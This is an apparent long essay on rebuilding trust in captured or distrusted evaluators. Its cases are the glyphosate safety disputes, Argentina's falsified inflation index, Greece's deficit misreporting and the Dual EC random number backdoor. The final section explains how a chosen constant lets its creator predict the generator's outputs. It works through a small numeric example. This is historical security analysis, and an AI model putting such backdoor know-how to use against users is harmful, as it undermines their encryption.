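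IARC relied on trend tests. EFSA gave weight to the lack of significant differences between pairs of groups and to tumours increasing only at very high doses. The numbers above, which are close to the original counts in a 1983 mouse study, show how fragile such results can be. When the slides were later re-examined, a tumour was reported in one untreated mouse. Counting that tumour raises the p-value from 1.9% to 6.3%, so the trend is no longer significant.

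Both agencies assessed glyphosate under general rules they had not written specifically for it, so their disagreement is not in itself a sign of politicization. But each side came to suspect that interested parties had influenced the other.

### The Monsanto papers and the case against IARC

Thousands of Americans with non-Hodgkin lymphoma sued Monsanto after the IARC decision, and the lawsuits made many of the company's internal documents public in 2017. In a February 2015 email, an employee proposed that Monsanto save money by writing parts of a scientific review itself. The outside experts "would just edit & sign their names so to speak", according to California Insider's *Journal Retracts Paper Often Cited in Saying Roundup Ingredient Glyphosate Is Safe*. The employee added that Monsanto had handled "Williams Kroes & Munro, 2000" that way, referring to a much-cited review in which Gary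 Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro found no health risk to humans.

Monsanto replied that its scientists had not done enough to count as authors and that the review thanked them in its acknowledgements. EFSA replied that the review had little influence on its conclusion because its experts had examined the original studies. That is a good answer to the charge that ghostwriting had misled EFSA, but the public could not verify it in 2017 because most of the original studies were still secret. Critics also found long passages from the manufacturers' application in the German assessment that EFSA had built on. The German authority said that assessors routinely reuse an applicant's text when they agree with it.

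IARC faced accusations too. Reuters reported in 2017 that Aaron Blair, who chaired the IARC panel, had known of unpublished data from a study of American pesticide users that showed no link between glyphosate and cancer. Blair said under oath that the data would have made IARC less likely to reach its verdict. IARC replied that its rules exclude unpublished results. The study, published in November 2017, covered more than 54,000 people and found no overall link between glyphosate and non-Hodgkin lymphoma.

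Critics also objected to Christopher Portier, a statistician who advised the panel while working part-time for an environmental group. Soon after the decision, he took paid work for lawyers suing Monsanto. Portier answered that he had no vote on the panel and that the legal work came later. Reuters then compared a draft of IARC's chapter on animal studies with the final version and found that the panel had deleted several conclusions favourable to glyphosate. According to IARC, most of these conclusions came from an article that had a Monsanto co-author and did not give enough data for the panel to check.

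The evidence against Monsanto is stronger, because an employee described the ghostwriting in writing, while nobody has shown that a lawyer or campaigner wrote any of IARC's text. But the Blair episode exposed a weakness in IARC's rule against unpublished evidence. The rule keeps out studies that nobody can check, but it can also keep out a good study that has not been published yet.

### Registering and publishing the studies

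In 2017 more than a million Europeans signed a petition to ban glyphosate and to base pesticide approvals only on published studies. That November, EU governments renewed glyphosate's approval for five years. The Commission refused the ban but promised more openness. In March 2019 an EU court ordered EFSA to release unpublished parts of the glyphosate studies. Regulation (EU) 2019/1381 followed in June 2019 and took effect in March 2021. It covers pesticides and other products that need EFSA's assessment, such as food additives and genetically modified crops.

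Under the regulation, a company that commissions a study for an application and the laboratory that conducts it must both register the study with EFSA before it begins. When the company applies, EFSA compares the application with the register. If the application omits a registered study or includes an unregistered one, the company must give a good reason or face a delay of at least six months. EFSA publishes the studies at an early stage and invites the public to point out other evidence. Companies can keep some details secret, such as manufacturing processes, if they show that disclosure would harm them. Competitors can read the studies but cannot use them to support their own applications.

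Registering studies makes it harder to hide bad results. Suppose that a substance is harmful and that each study has a 60% chance of revealing the harm. A company that runs one study and has to submit it will get a reassuring result 40% of the time. A company that can secretly run three studies and discard the bad ones will have at least one reassuring study 78% of the time (1 − 0.6³).

Under the regulation, manufacturers still commission and pay for the studies and choose the laboratories, although the Commission can ask EFSA to commission its own study in exceptional cases of serious controversy. Europeans who distrusted the studies because Monsanto had funded them could now read them, but their objection to the funding still applied.

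### The 2023 renewal and what followed

Glyphosate was only a partial test of the new rules, because its manufacturers had applied for renewal before those rules took effect. The companies and EFSA published the studies anyway. France, Hungary, the Netherlands and Sweden shared the initial assessment, which Germany had done alone in the previous review. In 2022, the European Chemicals Agency again decided that the evidence did not justify classifying glyphosate as a carcinogen.

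In July 2023 EFSA reported that its review of glyphosate had found no "critical areas of concern", its term for problems that affect every proposed use of a pesticide. It also reported a high long-term risk to wild mammals in 12 of the 23 proposed uses, and gaps in the data on diet and aquatic plants. EFSA's finding did not settle the matter for EU governments, some of which also cared about biodiversity or voters at home. They voted twice without reaching the required majority for or against renewal, so the decision fell to the Commission, which renewed the approval until December 2033.

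*Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology*, the journal that published the Williams review, retracted it in December 2025, eight years after the revelations about it. *Landmark glyphosate safety study retracted for Monsanto ghostwriting, other ethics problems*, by the campaign group U.S. Right to Know, quotes the editor, Martin van den Berg, as writing that the review relied solely on unpublished Monsanto studies and ignored other long-term studies available at the time. According to the retraction notice, which Nestle (2026) reproduces in part, it is also unclear which sections Monsanto employees wrote, and the authors may have received undisclosed payments. A campaigner quoted by GMWatch said the editor told them that a paper by the historian Naomi Oreskes and a formal complaint finally prompted the journal to act.

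Because the paper was a review, its retraction removes what had looked like an independent judgement of the experiments but leaves the experiments in place. The US Environmental Protection Agency said that it had reviewed more than 6,000 studies and that its current assessment would not rely on the paper, according to The New Lede's *Citing “serious ethical concerns,” journal retracts key Monsanto Roundup safety study* (2025). Some toxicologists object to the retraction. In *Retraction of the landmark glyphosate safety publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro* (2026), Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues called for the journal to reverse it.

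The dispute continued in late 2026. In September the European Chemicals Agency reviewed a new study suggesting that glyphosate causes cancer even at doses regulators consider safe, but stood by its 2022 decision, according to Henderson's *EU Reaffirms Stance That Glyphosate is Not Carcinogenic After Considering New Data*. The same month Aurelia Stiftung, a German foundation, announced in *Glyphosat* (2026) that it had sued the Commission for refusing to carry out a final court judgment on glyphosate's approval. French campaigners were waiting for a ruling on the 2023 renewal after a hearing in April, according to Agir pour l'Environnement's *Glyphosate : une décision juridique portée disparue ?* (2026).

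Britain, now outside the EU, is running its own review of glyphosate. The Health and Safety Executive opened a 60-day consultation on its draft assessment on 3 December 2026 and extended the current approval to 29 December 2027, according to its *Public consultation opens on the renewal assessment of glyphosate in Great Britain* (2026).

EU governments have backed longer approval periods for pesticides. In *EU Member States back weakening of pesticide safety* (2026), the campaign group PAN Europe condemns the change as a rollback of safeguards. Companies must submit their evidence for public scrutiny when they renew an approval, so longer approvals would probably make that scrutiny less frequent.

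### Did openness persuade anyone?

Publication gave the critics plenty of data to analyse. In a 2020 paper in *Environmental Health*, Portier reanalysed 13 animal studies using tumour counts from regulatory documents and the scientific literature, and reported 37 significant tumour findings. Regulators usually reply that each study allows tests on many types of tumour, so some will look significant by chance. In 500 independent tests of a harmless substance, about 25 would be significant at the 5% level. Portier argues that the same tumours turn up in several studies, which chance does not easily explain. Other statisticians can check both arguments because the data are public, but neither side has given way.

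There is little sign that openness won over the organized critics, who have continued to sue and campaign. It also did little for the regulators' defenders, who already trusted the studies. But it made the dispute more precise, since people who once argued about secret data can now argue about the data on individual mice. This is useful even if trust never rises, because mistakes are easier to find when outsiders can look for them.

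Surveys of the wider public show a small improvement. Interviewers questioned 26,374 people across the EU in March and April 2025 for EFSA's *2025 Eurobarometer on Food Safety in the EU* (2025). Of these, 68% knew that the EU has a separate institution for scientific advice on food safety, up seven points since 2022. According to the Finnish Food Authority's *European awareness of food safety has increased*, 70% trusted national authorities for information on food risks and 69% trusted EU institutions, both slightly more than in 2022. Trust in scientists was higher, at 84%. EFSA's *Food Safety in the EU* (2025) reports that pesticide residues were still the most common worry, at 39%, one point lower than in 2022.

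These figures cannot show that the regulation raised trust, because it was already in force at the time of the 2022 survey, the question asks about EU institutions in general, and the fieldwork came before the Williams retraction. Any effect may be modest. In experiments reported in *The Effect of Transparency on Trust in Government* (2013), Grimmelikhuijsen and colleagues found that transparency had little effect on trust in the Netherlands and South Korea, and sometimes lowered it.

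Most people will never read a pesticide dossier. In the 2025 survey, the most common reason people gave for paying no attention to food safety information was that they take it for granted that the food on sale is safe (41%). Another 27% said the information is often too technical.

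## Falsified statistics in Argentina and Greece, 2004 to 2026

Argentina's government understated inflation from 2007 to 2015, although anyone who bought groceries could see prices rising. Greece understated its budget deficit, which citizens could not observe for themselves. Both countries later rebuilt their statistics offices and let outside institutions check the new figures. Those institutions accepted the figures within a year, but the Greek courts took 15 years to clear the statistician who had corrected the deficit.

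### How Argentina took over its price index

Argentina's national statistics institute, INDEC, had been among the best in Latin America since its founding in 1968, according to the Wilson Center's *Lies, damn lies*. Its troubles began after inflation passed 12% in 2005. Cavallo, Cruces and Perez-Truglia (2016), in *Learning from Potentially Biased Statistics*, describe how the government first tried to get a lower figure from the existing staff. In February 2006 Guillermo Moreno, the secretary of interior commerce, sought access to confidential data behind the consumer price index. The government asked INDEC which stores its price collectors visited, which would have let officials pressure them. It also wanted INDEC to give less weight to products whose prices were rising fast, and to use government-controlled prices even for goods that stores did not have in stock.

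In January 2007 Moreno's assistant, Beatriz Paglieri, arrived at INDEC, supposedly for a month, to check its latest estimates. Within weeks the government had removed Graciela Bevacqua, the statistician in charge of the index, and given Paglieri her job. Bevacqua ran the team that calculated the figure, unlike the US labor statistics commissioner whom President Trump dismissed in 2025. Official monthly inflation fell from 1.1% in January to 0.4% in February and kept falling.

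INDEC announced that it had changed its methods but never disclosed how, and it stopped publishing several detailed series that outsiders could have used to check the total. In September 2007 it altered the inflation rate of Mendoza province before publishing it. In May 2008 it dropped a national index that used prices from seven provinces. INDEC's employees told the public what was happening and demonstrated every month. In 2008 the government cut their wages, and its supporters assaulted some of them at the finance ministry.

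Other people began to measure inflation themselves. Bevacqua led a think tank that followed INDEC's old method, several provinces kept publishing their own indexes, and private economists tracked small baskets of goods. In February 2011 Moreno demanded to see the private consultants' methods, and most refused. The government fined some of them 500,000 pesos in March. A judge rejected the fines in May, but in September the consultants received letters threatening criminal prosecution if they kept publishing. Opposition members of Congress, whom the government could not prosecute, began publishing a monthly average of the private estimates instead.

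### An index built from supermarket websites

The economist Alberto Cavallo could collect prices from abroad, so the government could not easily obstruct his work. From October 2007 his software visited the websites of large supermarkets every day and recorded the price of every product. To turn these prices into an index, Cavallo (2013, *Online and Official Price Indexes*) calculated each product's daily price change and took the geometric mean within each category. If one carton of milk rose by 4% and another stayed the same, for example, the milk index rose by about 2%. He then averaged the categories, using the weights from the official index.

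Prices on one supermarket's website might differ from prices in the country as a whole, so Cavallo tried the same approach in four other countries. In Chile, average annual inflation was 3.00% in the online index and 3.19% in the comparable official figures. In Venezuela, the rates were 27.43% and 29.38%. The averages were also close in Brazil and Colombia.

In Argentina, inflation measured from online prices averaged 20.14% a year from October 2007 to March 2011, while the official inflation rate for the same kinds of goods averaged 8.38%. Over the whole period, the online index more than doubled and the official index rose by 35%.

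Cavallo tested several innocent explanations for the gap between online and official inflation. A second supermarket, which sold only online to richer customers, also showed much higher inflation than the official data. So did an index of 597 products that had been under price controls at some point. He then copied INDEC's basic food basket, a list of only 45 goods with published weights. Its cost rose by 91% online and 31% in the official series. When striking farmers blocked roads in March 2008, the online price of the basket jumped, but the official price hardly moved.

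Although the official rate was far too low, it rose and fell with the online rate. An index that used one-third of each day's online inflation came very close to the official one. From this pattern, Cavallo suspected that the government was reducing the final figure, which only a handful of people see before publication, instead of altering thousands of individual prices. The evidence that the index was wrong does not depend on this suspicion. His data covered only food, drink and household products, about half of the Argentine index by weight, but the other unofficial indexes gave similar results from different sources.

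The false index distorted other figures too. INDEC uses the cost of the food basket to count people in extreme poverty. Calculated with online prices, the share in early 2011 was 6.69% instead of 2.5%. Cavallo roughly estimated that the economy grew by about 0.5% in the year to March 2011, compared with the official 10%. The government did not seem to believe its own index, since it raised the minimum wage by about 25% in both 2011 and 2012.

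Why Argentina's government kept up the deception is less clear. Low official inflation reduced payments on inflation-linked bonds, but the savings were small compared with the damage to the economy. Cavallo thinks the government probably meant to hide a rise in inflation it expected to be temporary, and then found it harder every year to admit the lie.

### What people did with figures they distrusted

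Investors quickly pushed down the price of inflation-linked bonds and demanded higher interest to lend to the government. It paid 15% on debt it sold to Venezuela in 2008, though a world financial crisis was also raising borrowing costs that year. Much of what the government saved on the linked bonds came at the expense of its own pension funds, which held most of them.

Households also stopped following the official index. A monthly survey by Torcuato Di Tella University asked people how much inflation they expected over the next year. Cavallo and colleagues show that the answers soon moved away from the official rate and towards unofficial rates, which averaged about ten percentage points higher.

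People who distrust a statistic can ignore it, or they can correct it for the bias they suspect. Cavallo and colleagues describe the second response with a formula for what a person should believe about inflation after seeing both kinds of figure:

new belief = (1 − *a* − *b*) × old belief + *a* × unofficial rate + *b* × (official rate − suspected bias)

Here *a* and *b* are the weights that the person gives to the two sources. Suppose someone thinks inflation is 25%, believes the official rate is ten points too low, and hears that the official rate is 10%. The suspected bias is −10, so this person reads the figure as 20%. With a weight of 0.3 on the official source and no unofficial news, the new belief is 23.5%. Someone who trusted the government would lower their estimate to 20.5%, and someone who ignored the official rate would stay at 25%.

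In December 2012 the researchers tested this in an online opinion survey of 3,138 Argentines. A control group received no information. Everyone else read one randomly assigned sentence saying that inflation over the past year had been 10%, 20% or 30%, according to either an official indicator from INDEC or an unofficial one. The researchers then asked respondents what they thought inflation had really been.

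None of the messages was false. INDEC's official price index showed inflation of about 10%, while its GDP deflator and wage growth figures, which people sometimes use to gauge inflation, showed about 20% and 30%. The researchers took the low unofficial figure from a think tank close to the government.

| Rate in the message | Average belief if the source was official | Average belief if the source was unofficial |
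|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28.6% | 26.4% |
| 20% | 33.6% | 28.9% |
| 30% | 42.1% | 34.8% |

People clearly used the official figures, because their answers rose with the rate in the message, but they did not take them at face value. The same rate produced a higher answer when it came from INDEC. An official 10% had almost the same effect as an unofficial 20%, and an official 20% almost the same as an unofficial 30%. On average, people seem to have added about ten points to the government's figure, which was the actual gap between official and unofficial figures.

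The control group's average was 28.3%, so the actual official rate of 10% did not change the average belief. Many people had probably heard the rate and corrected for it before the survey.

In the sample, 61% held a college degree or similar qualification, compared with 16% of all adults. Only 24% said they had voted for President Cristina Fernández de Kirchner in 2011, when she won 54% of the vote. People also tend to shift their answers towards any number they have just read. In an earlier study, the same researchers found that only about half of the reaction to such messages reflected real learning. This casts doubt on the size of the effects, but it does not explain why an official figure of 20% raised people's answers more than an unofficial one.

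Argentines could make this correction because the bias was fairly steady and newspapers constantly reported alternative estimates. If the official rate had been five points too low one month and fifteen the next, people could not have worked out the true rate just from knowing that the official one was false. A captured evaluator that clears every AI system is worse, because nobody can use its verdicts to work out which systems should have passed.

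The researchers suggest that Argentines had learned to suspect any low inflation figure, whoever produced it. Between September 2008 and July 2009, unofficial inflation fell by 13 percentage points, but expected inflation fell by only seven. In the experiment, raising the inflation rate in the message from 20% to 30% changed people's beliefs roughly twice as much as raising it from 10% to 20%. The researchers had no data from before 2007 to test their idea, and the statistical evidence for the difference is only moderate (*p* = 0.07).

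People also discount statistics that experts consider sound. In a US survey that Cavallo and colleagues cite, 32% of respondents did not trust official inflation figures, and their inflation expectations were on average 50% higher than those of respondents who did.

### Censure, then a new index

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) requires its members to supply accurate economic data. It found Argentina in breach of this duty in July 2011, issued a statement of concern in September 2012 and formally censured the country on 1 February 2013, according to the IMF (2016). It had never censured a member over its data before. The Wilson Center argues that the censure made it harder for the government to dismiss critics at home as political opponents.

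The censure did not produce honest figures, and a new price index was of little use while the same government controlled INDEC. The index, introduced in January 2014, at first agreed with the unofficial ones but began to diverge from them again within months. In April the government stopped publishing the poverty rate.

That changed when Mauricio Macri, who had campaigned on restoring INDEC's credibility, became president in December 2015. To run the institute, he appointed Jorge Todesca, an economist whom the previous government had tried to fine for publishing his own inflation estimates. Todesca compared INDEC to "scorched earth" and suspended the price index. Argentina had no national inflation figure for about half a year, which was awkward for the government but kept it from issuing more figures that the public distrusted.

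Bevacqua returned as technical director, announced in January that a new index would take eight months, and lost her job again in February. Stauffer (2016) reports in *Lies, damned lies, and statistics* that Todesca dismissed 30 of INDEC's 40 section directors in his first two months. The dismissals removed people who had worked under the old regime, but a later government could use the same power to remove honest statisticians.

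The first new index, published in June 2016, showed that prices in and around Buenos Aires had risen by 4.2% in May, above market expectations. The figure was unwelcome to the government, but less so than it would have been later, because Macri could still blame his predecessor. Many analysts called it the first reliable price report in nearly a decade. Some critics thought Todesca had moved too fast. He had no time for a new survey of what households buy, so he adapted one from 2004 and 2005 and expected to have a replacement ready in 2018.

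In August the IMF (2016) praised INDEC's openness but wanted to see more of how the new index worked in practice. On 9 November it lifted the censure, less than five months after the index's first release. The IMF had also worked with INDEC on its methods, so it had more evidence than a few monthly figures, but it could not tell whether a future government would interfere with the office.

The people who ran Inflación Verdadera, the website where Cavallo had published his online index, stopped producing an index for Argentina in February 2018 to concentrate on other work. This is a small sign that the official index was regaining credibility, because people who run an alternative are unlikely to give it up if they think the public still needs it.

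The evidence about investors is more ambiguous. The Wilson Center calls INDEC's revival essential to the better investment climate, and notes that the IMF agreed to lend Argentina $50 billion only two years after lifting the censure. But Argentina sold $16.5 billion of bonds in April 2016, after settling with creditors from an earlier default and while INDEC was not publishing any inflation rate. Those buyers cannot have been responding to a trustworthy index.

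### The postponed update of 2026

The spending survey that Todesca had planned took place in 2017 and 2018, but in early 2026 the index still used weights from 2004 and 2005. The basket included fax machines and video rentals but left out streaming services. INDEC's head, Marco Lavagna, had prepared an index based on the newer survey and announced its release date. He resigned on 2 February, eight days before that date, because the government had decided to postpone the release.

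Lavagna had run INDEC since December 2019, first under a Peronist president and then under his libertarian opponent, Javier Milei. His presence made it easier to believe the fall in annual inflation from 211.4% in 2023 to 31.5% in 2025, Milei's main achievement. The economy minister, Luis Caputo, called Lavagna's departure friendly and said there was "nothing to hide", according to the Buenos Aires Times' *Government denies interference after INDEC chief's departure* (2026). He said the government accepted the new method but wanted to wait until it had brought inflation completely under control before introducing it. INDEC's technical director, Pedro Lines, replaced Lavagna.

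Opposition politicians accused the government of protecting Milei's reputation. Congresswoman Julia Strada called the delay "a trick" in Reuters' *In Argentina, inflation data dispute kindles fears of political meddling* (2026). The opposition had earlier accused Lavagna himself of putting off the update until after the 2025 elections, so it was not a neutral judge either.

The main practical difference between the two indexes is the weight of public utilities such as electricity, gas and water, which is 9.4% in the old index and 14.5% in the new one. The government was raising utility prices quickly. Caputo's explanation does little to support his position, because it makes the choice of method depend on the result.

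As of November 2026, Argentina had still not made the update it had promised the IMF. Perfil's *La inflación de octubre fue del 2,2%* (2026) reports that when the consultancy Equilibra recalculated the index with the newer weights, October inflation was 2.4% instead of 2.2%, and the price increase since the start of the year was 28.1% instead of 26.3%. In August, Los Andes' *De cuánto hubiera sido la inflación de julio* had also reported private simulations showing higher inflation for the year.

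By a rough calculation, October's gap comes from the larger weight that the new basket gives utilities. Electricity and gas prices rose 6.4% that month. If all utility prices rose that much, the rest of the old basket must have risen about 1.8% to give the official 2.2%. Giving utilities their new weight raises the total to 2.4%. The new weights would lower the total in a month when utility prices rise less than others, which is why Santiago Casas, an economist quoted by Perfil, warns against concluding that the official index is always too low.

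Inflation figures from the city of Buenos Aires and INDEC can differ without any manipulation because the two indexes cover different places. The city's own statistics office put July inflation at 2.9%, according to El Diario de La Pampa's *Por qué se aceleró fuerte la inflación porteña en julio* (2026). INDEC's national figure was 2.1%, according to Jueguen's *La inflación cortó la racha a la baja* (2026).

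The 2026 dispute is much milder than the one in 2007. Nobody has shown that INDEC altered a price, and its critics use its own data to calculate what the new index would show. After 2007, critics had to collect prices themselves by sending people into shops or writing software. Even so, a delay that might seem purely technical elsewhere arouses suspicion in Argentina because INDEC has falsified statistics before.

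### What Greece left out of its deficit

Members of the European Union are supposed to keep their budget deficits within 3% of gross domestic product (GDP), and countries must meet this limit to join the euro. Each government compiles its own figures and sends them twice a year to Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, which checks them. Greece joined the euro in 2001 based on its figures for 1999.

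In 2004 a newly elected Greek government reviewed its predecessor's accounts, and that November Eurostat published a report on the corrected figures.

| Year | Deficit first reported, % of GDP | Deficit after the 2004 revision, % of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 1.8 | 3.4 |
| 2000 | 2.0 | 4.1 |
| 2001 | 1.4 | 3.7 |
| 2002 | 1.4 | 3.7 |
| 2003 | 1.7 | 4.6 |

Greece had therefore been over the limit in the year that qualified it for the euro. It had left out much of its military equipment spending, overstated the surpluses of its social security funds, and omitted some of the interest building up on its debt. The rules left room for different ways of counting weapons. Greece had counted them on delivery rather than on payment, but its delivery records were badly incomplete. The new government counted payments instead, which put more spending into its predecessor's years. The opposition accused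 it of making the past look worse to make its own budgets look better.

Over the next five years, Eurostat repeatedly published Greek data with formal reservations, but it could not inspect the underlying accounts as an auditor would. The European Commission asked for such powers in 2005, and member governments refused.

The second round of revisions also followed an election. In April 2009 Greece reported a deficit of 5.0% of GDP for 2008 and forecast 3.7% for 2009. In October a new government raised these figures to 7.7% and 12.5%. Much of the increase in the forecast came from a recession that had cut tax receipts and from the outgoing government's overspending before the election. But in January 2010 a Commission report concluded that Greece had also deliberately misreported its accounts.

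The Commission's report only partly vindicated the new government. On the finance ministry's instructions, officials had added €2.5 billion of unpaid hospital bills, about 1% of GDP, to the 2008 deficit. The statistics office had objected, and nobody yet knew how much the hospitals owed or which years the bills belonged to. Although the old government had a reason to hide the deficit, the new one had a reason to exaggerate what it inherited, so its upward revision was not an admission against its own interest.

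On 22 April 2010 Eurostat put Greece's 2009 deficit at 13.6% of GDP and warned that the figure might still rise. Greece asked for a rescue the next day, and in May other euro countries and the IMF agreed to lend it €110 billion.

### ELSTAT and the prosecution of Andreas Georgiou

Greece's statistics office had been part of the finance ministry. In March 2010, a law replaced it with an independent body, the Hellenic Statistical Authority (ELSTAT), which answers to parliament. Its first president was Andreas Georgiou, a Greek economist who had spent 21 years at the IMF. He took office in August, and in November he reported a 2009 deficit of 15.4% of GDP and revised public debt from about 115% of GDP to 127%. Eurostat, whose staff had visited Athens repeatedly to check the accounts, published the figures without reservations.

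One reason for the increase was that ELSTAT now counted 17 public enterprises as part of the government. Under European rules, a state-owned company counts as part of the government if its sales cover less than half of its costs. For example, a state railway might spend €100 million a year, earn €30 million from tickets, get a €20 million subsidy and borrow the remaining €50 million. Only the subsidy adds to the government's deficit if the railway counts as a business, but the €50 million of borrowing is added too if it counts as part of the government.

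ELSTAT also corrected the accounting for some currency swaps. In 2001 Goldman Sachs had exchanged some of Greece's foreign debt into euros at artificial exchange rates, which made the debt look about €2.4 billion smaller. Greece would repay the difference over the following years, so the deal was really a loan. By 2009 the deal added more than €5 billion to the corrected debt.

In 2011 a member of ELSTAT's board accused Georgiou of inflating the deficit figure to justify harsher austerity. In 2013 prosecutors charged him and two colleagues with offences that carried a possible life sentence. Politicians from both left and right supported the accusation.

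The evidence was heavily against the claim that Georgiou had inflated the deficit. The rule on public enterprises applied to every EU country, and Eurostat had said before he arrived that Greece would have to correct how it accounted for the enterprises and the swaps. The rescue loan also came before he took office. His critics could point out that in April Eurostat had expected the deficit to be revised up by only 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points, and it was revised up by 1.8. But Eurostat had checked the larger revision, and it accepted Greece's data in every round during his five years in charge.

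Judges dismissed the main charges against Georgiou more than once, but higher courts revived them, and the case did not end until 2019. He also faced a lesser charge of breach of duty for sending the deficit figures to Eurostat without letting ELSTAT's board vote on them. He had not let the board vote because the European code of practice for statistics makes the head of an office solely responsible for its methods and releases. A court acquitted him in 2016, but a prosecutor had the acquittal set aside. In August 2017 another court convicted him and gave him a suspended two-year sentence.

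In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Greece had denied Georgiou a fair hearing, because its supreme court gave no reason for refusing to refer a question about the European code to the EU's court. In September 2026 the supreme court annulled his conviction, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Grecia, l’uomo della verità sui conti assolto dopo 15 anni di persecuzioni* (2026). bankingnews.gr's *Δικαιώθηκε μετά από 15 χρόνια ο άνθρωπος που «έσπασε» το απόστημα* (2026) also presents the ruling as a vindication after 15 years.

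### Who accepted the new figures

In both countries, outside auditors were the first to trust the official statistics again. Eurostat accepted Greece's accounts eight months after the law that created ELSTAT, and the IMF lifted Argentina's censure eleven months after Macri took office. Both could examine methods that the public could not, and both could withhold approval until they were satisfied. Earlier checks had failed. Eurostat had accepted the figures that got Greece into the euro, and years of IMF pressure had not stopped Argentina's government from falsifying its price index. Outside checks worked once a government wanted them to, and in Greece the urgent need to borrow helped. In 2010 the EU also gave Eurostat stronger powers to inspect national accounts.

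Investors were willing to lend to Argentina again before it had a new price index. Greece's corrected accounts, however, showed that it owed more than investors had thought, so they could believe ELSTAT's figures completely and still refuse to lend. In 2012 Greece imposed heavy losses on its private bondholders.

Todesca had an easier task than Georgiou in winning the public's trust at home. Argentines already believed that inflation was high, and private indexes had shown this for years, so his figures confirmed what they thought. The government that had falsified the statistics had also just lost power. Greeks had no independent estimate of the deficit to compare with ELSTAT's, and could not check it against their own experience. ELSTAT's figures were also published alongside cuts to wages and pensions. Eurostat's approval was strong evidence to foreign statisticians, but it proved little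 to Greeks who already suspected the creditors of wanting a large deficit, because Eurostat is part of the European Commission, which was helping to supervise the cuts.

ELSTAT's legal independence protected its figures from ministers who wanted to change them, but its head, Georgiou, could still be prosecuted over them. Anyone considering the job after him knew that he had been taken to court even though Eurostat had accepted his figures every time.

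## The Dual EC random number standard, 2004 to 2013

Shoppers in Buenos Aires could tell that official inflation was too low, but people who use encryption cannot tell whether it is any good, because weak encryption scrambles and unscrambles messages just as strong encryption does. In June 2006 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a standard that included Dual EC, a random number generator supplied by the National Security Agency (NSA). Whoever chose two of the generator's constants could keep a secret key to other people's encryption. Several cryptographers knew this before the standard came out, but NIST did not advise against using Dual EC until 2013.

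### Why encryption needs unpredictable numbers

When a browser connects to a bank, the two computers agree on a key, a long secret number that they use to scramble their messages. If a spy can predict the key, the strength of the rest of the system does not matter. Computers follow instructions, so they have trouble producing unpredictable numbers. They collect a little randomness from physical events inside the machine, and a program called a pseudorandom number generator uses it to produce as many numbers as they need. Anyone who learns the generator's internal state can calculate every number it produces from then on.

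At the start of a secure connection, a web server sends a freshly generated random number that anyone on the network can read. Moments later, it may use the same generator to make a secret key. A good generator must therefore prevent eavesdroppers from using the public numbers to work out the secret ones.

Few programmers can judge for themselves whether a cryptographic method is secure, so they rely on published standards that experts are supposed to have checked. NIST, part of the Department of Commerce, writes these standards for the US government's unclassified systems, and companies around the world use them too. It also runs a certification programme in which laboratories test whether products follow the standards. The law requires NIST to consult the NSA, which has more cryptographers than anyone else. But the NSA also intercepts foreign communications, so it can benefit from a weakness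 that nobody else knows about.

### How the generator works

Dual EC is short for "dual elliptic curve". An elliptic curve is the set of points (*x*, *y*) that satisfy an equation of the form *y*² = *x*³ + *ax* + *b*. Cryptographers use whole numbers and keep only the remainder after dividing by a large prime, so the number of points is finite. A rule for adding two points always gives another point on the curve, and *sP* means the sum of *s* copies of the point *P*. A computer can calculate *sP* in a fraction of a millisecond, even if *s* has 77 digits. Nobody knows a practical way to find *s* from *P* and *sP*.

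The generator has a secret state, *s*, and two public points, *P* and *Q*, which are the same for every user of the standard version. Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015), in *Dual EC*, describe how it works on the most common curve:

1. Multiply *Q* by *s* and take the *x*-coordinate of the result, a number of 256 bits (binary digits).
2. Drop the first 16 bits and output the other 240.
3. Multiply *P* by *s*. The *x*-coordinate of the result becomes the new state.

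An eavesdropper who sees the output knows most of *sQ* but cannot work back to *s*, and without *s* there is supposed to be no way to calculate *sP*.

However, *P* is itself a multiple of *Q*. There is some number *d* for which *P* = *dQ*, and anyone who knows it can multiply the output point by *d*:

*d* × (*sQ*) = *s* × (*dQ*) = *sP*

This gives the next state without revealing *s*. The attacker first has to guess the 16 dropped bits, which have 65,536 possible values. About half of these do not match any point on the curve, so the attacker has roughly 32,768 left to test. For each one, the attacker predicts the next output and compares it with the real one.

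Finding *d* from *P* and *Q* is as hard as finding *s*, so outsiders cannot do it. But whoever creates the points can pick *d* first and then calculate *P* from *Q*.

### A small example

Powers of whole numbers behave similarly and are easier to follow. In this version, raising a number to the power *s* replaces multiplying a point by *s*, and every result is the remainder after division by 23.

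Let *Q* = 5 and *d* = 3. Then *P* = 5³ = 125, which leaves a remainder of 10. If the secret state is *s* = 4:

- The output is 5⁴ = 625, which leaves 4.
- The next state is 10⁴ = 10,000, which leaves 18.

The attacker sees only the output, 4, and raises it to the power *d* to get 4³ = 64, which leaves a remainder of 18. This is the next state, so the attacker can predict the next output, 5¹⁸, which leaves a remainder of 6.

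Dropping a bit from the output hardly helps. In five binary digits, the output 4 is 00100. If the generator drops the first digit, the attacker sees 0100, which could be 4 or 20. Cubing both gives possible next states of 18 and 19, which would produce outputs of 6 and 7. The attacker can then tell from the next output which guess was right.

With numbers this small, anyone could find *d* by trying every possibility. The real curve has about 10⁷⁷ possibilities, and even the best shortcuts known would take far too long.

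The designer can easily rule out the backdoor by scrambling a random text with a public formula and using the result as the *x*-coordinate of *Q*. Anyone can repeat the calculation, and the designer has no opportunity to choose *d*. John Kelsey, one of the NIST cryptographers who wrote the standard, acknowledges in *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review* that points can be chosen in a way that proves their creator knows no backdoor. NIST's standard included such a method, but apparently nobody ever used it.

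### Who knew, and when

The NSA designed Dual EC, and NIST worked with the agency on two overlapping standards that included it, NIST's own and one from a committee that writes standards for the American financial industry. In October 2004 Kelsey asked Don Johnson, who had presented Dual EC at a NIST workshop that summer, where *Q* came from. Johnson replied that *Q* was in essence the public key for some random private key. Anyone with that private key could calculate *d*. Johnson added that *Q* could have been generated another way, but that the NSA had "kyboshed" the idea and he was not allowed to discuss it publicly. Kelsey wrote ten years later that he had not understood why this mattered.

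By January 2005 Daniel Brown and Scott Vanstone of Certicom, a Canadian company, had discovered the possible backdoor. They applied for a patent on ways to use it, for example to give law enforcement access to encrypted messages, and on ways to prevent it. The US patent office sent the application to the Defense Department that spring to ask whether it should be kept secret. The department eventually advised against secrecy, and the application became public in July 2006. Bernstein and colleagues report that it went largely unnoticed until December 2013. Brown later said he had tried to make the problem known quietly and had expected the publicity that followed to make NIST withdraw the points.

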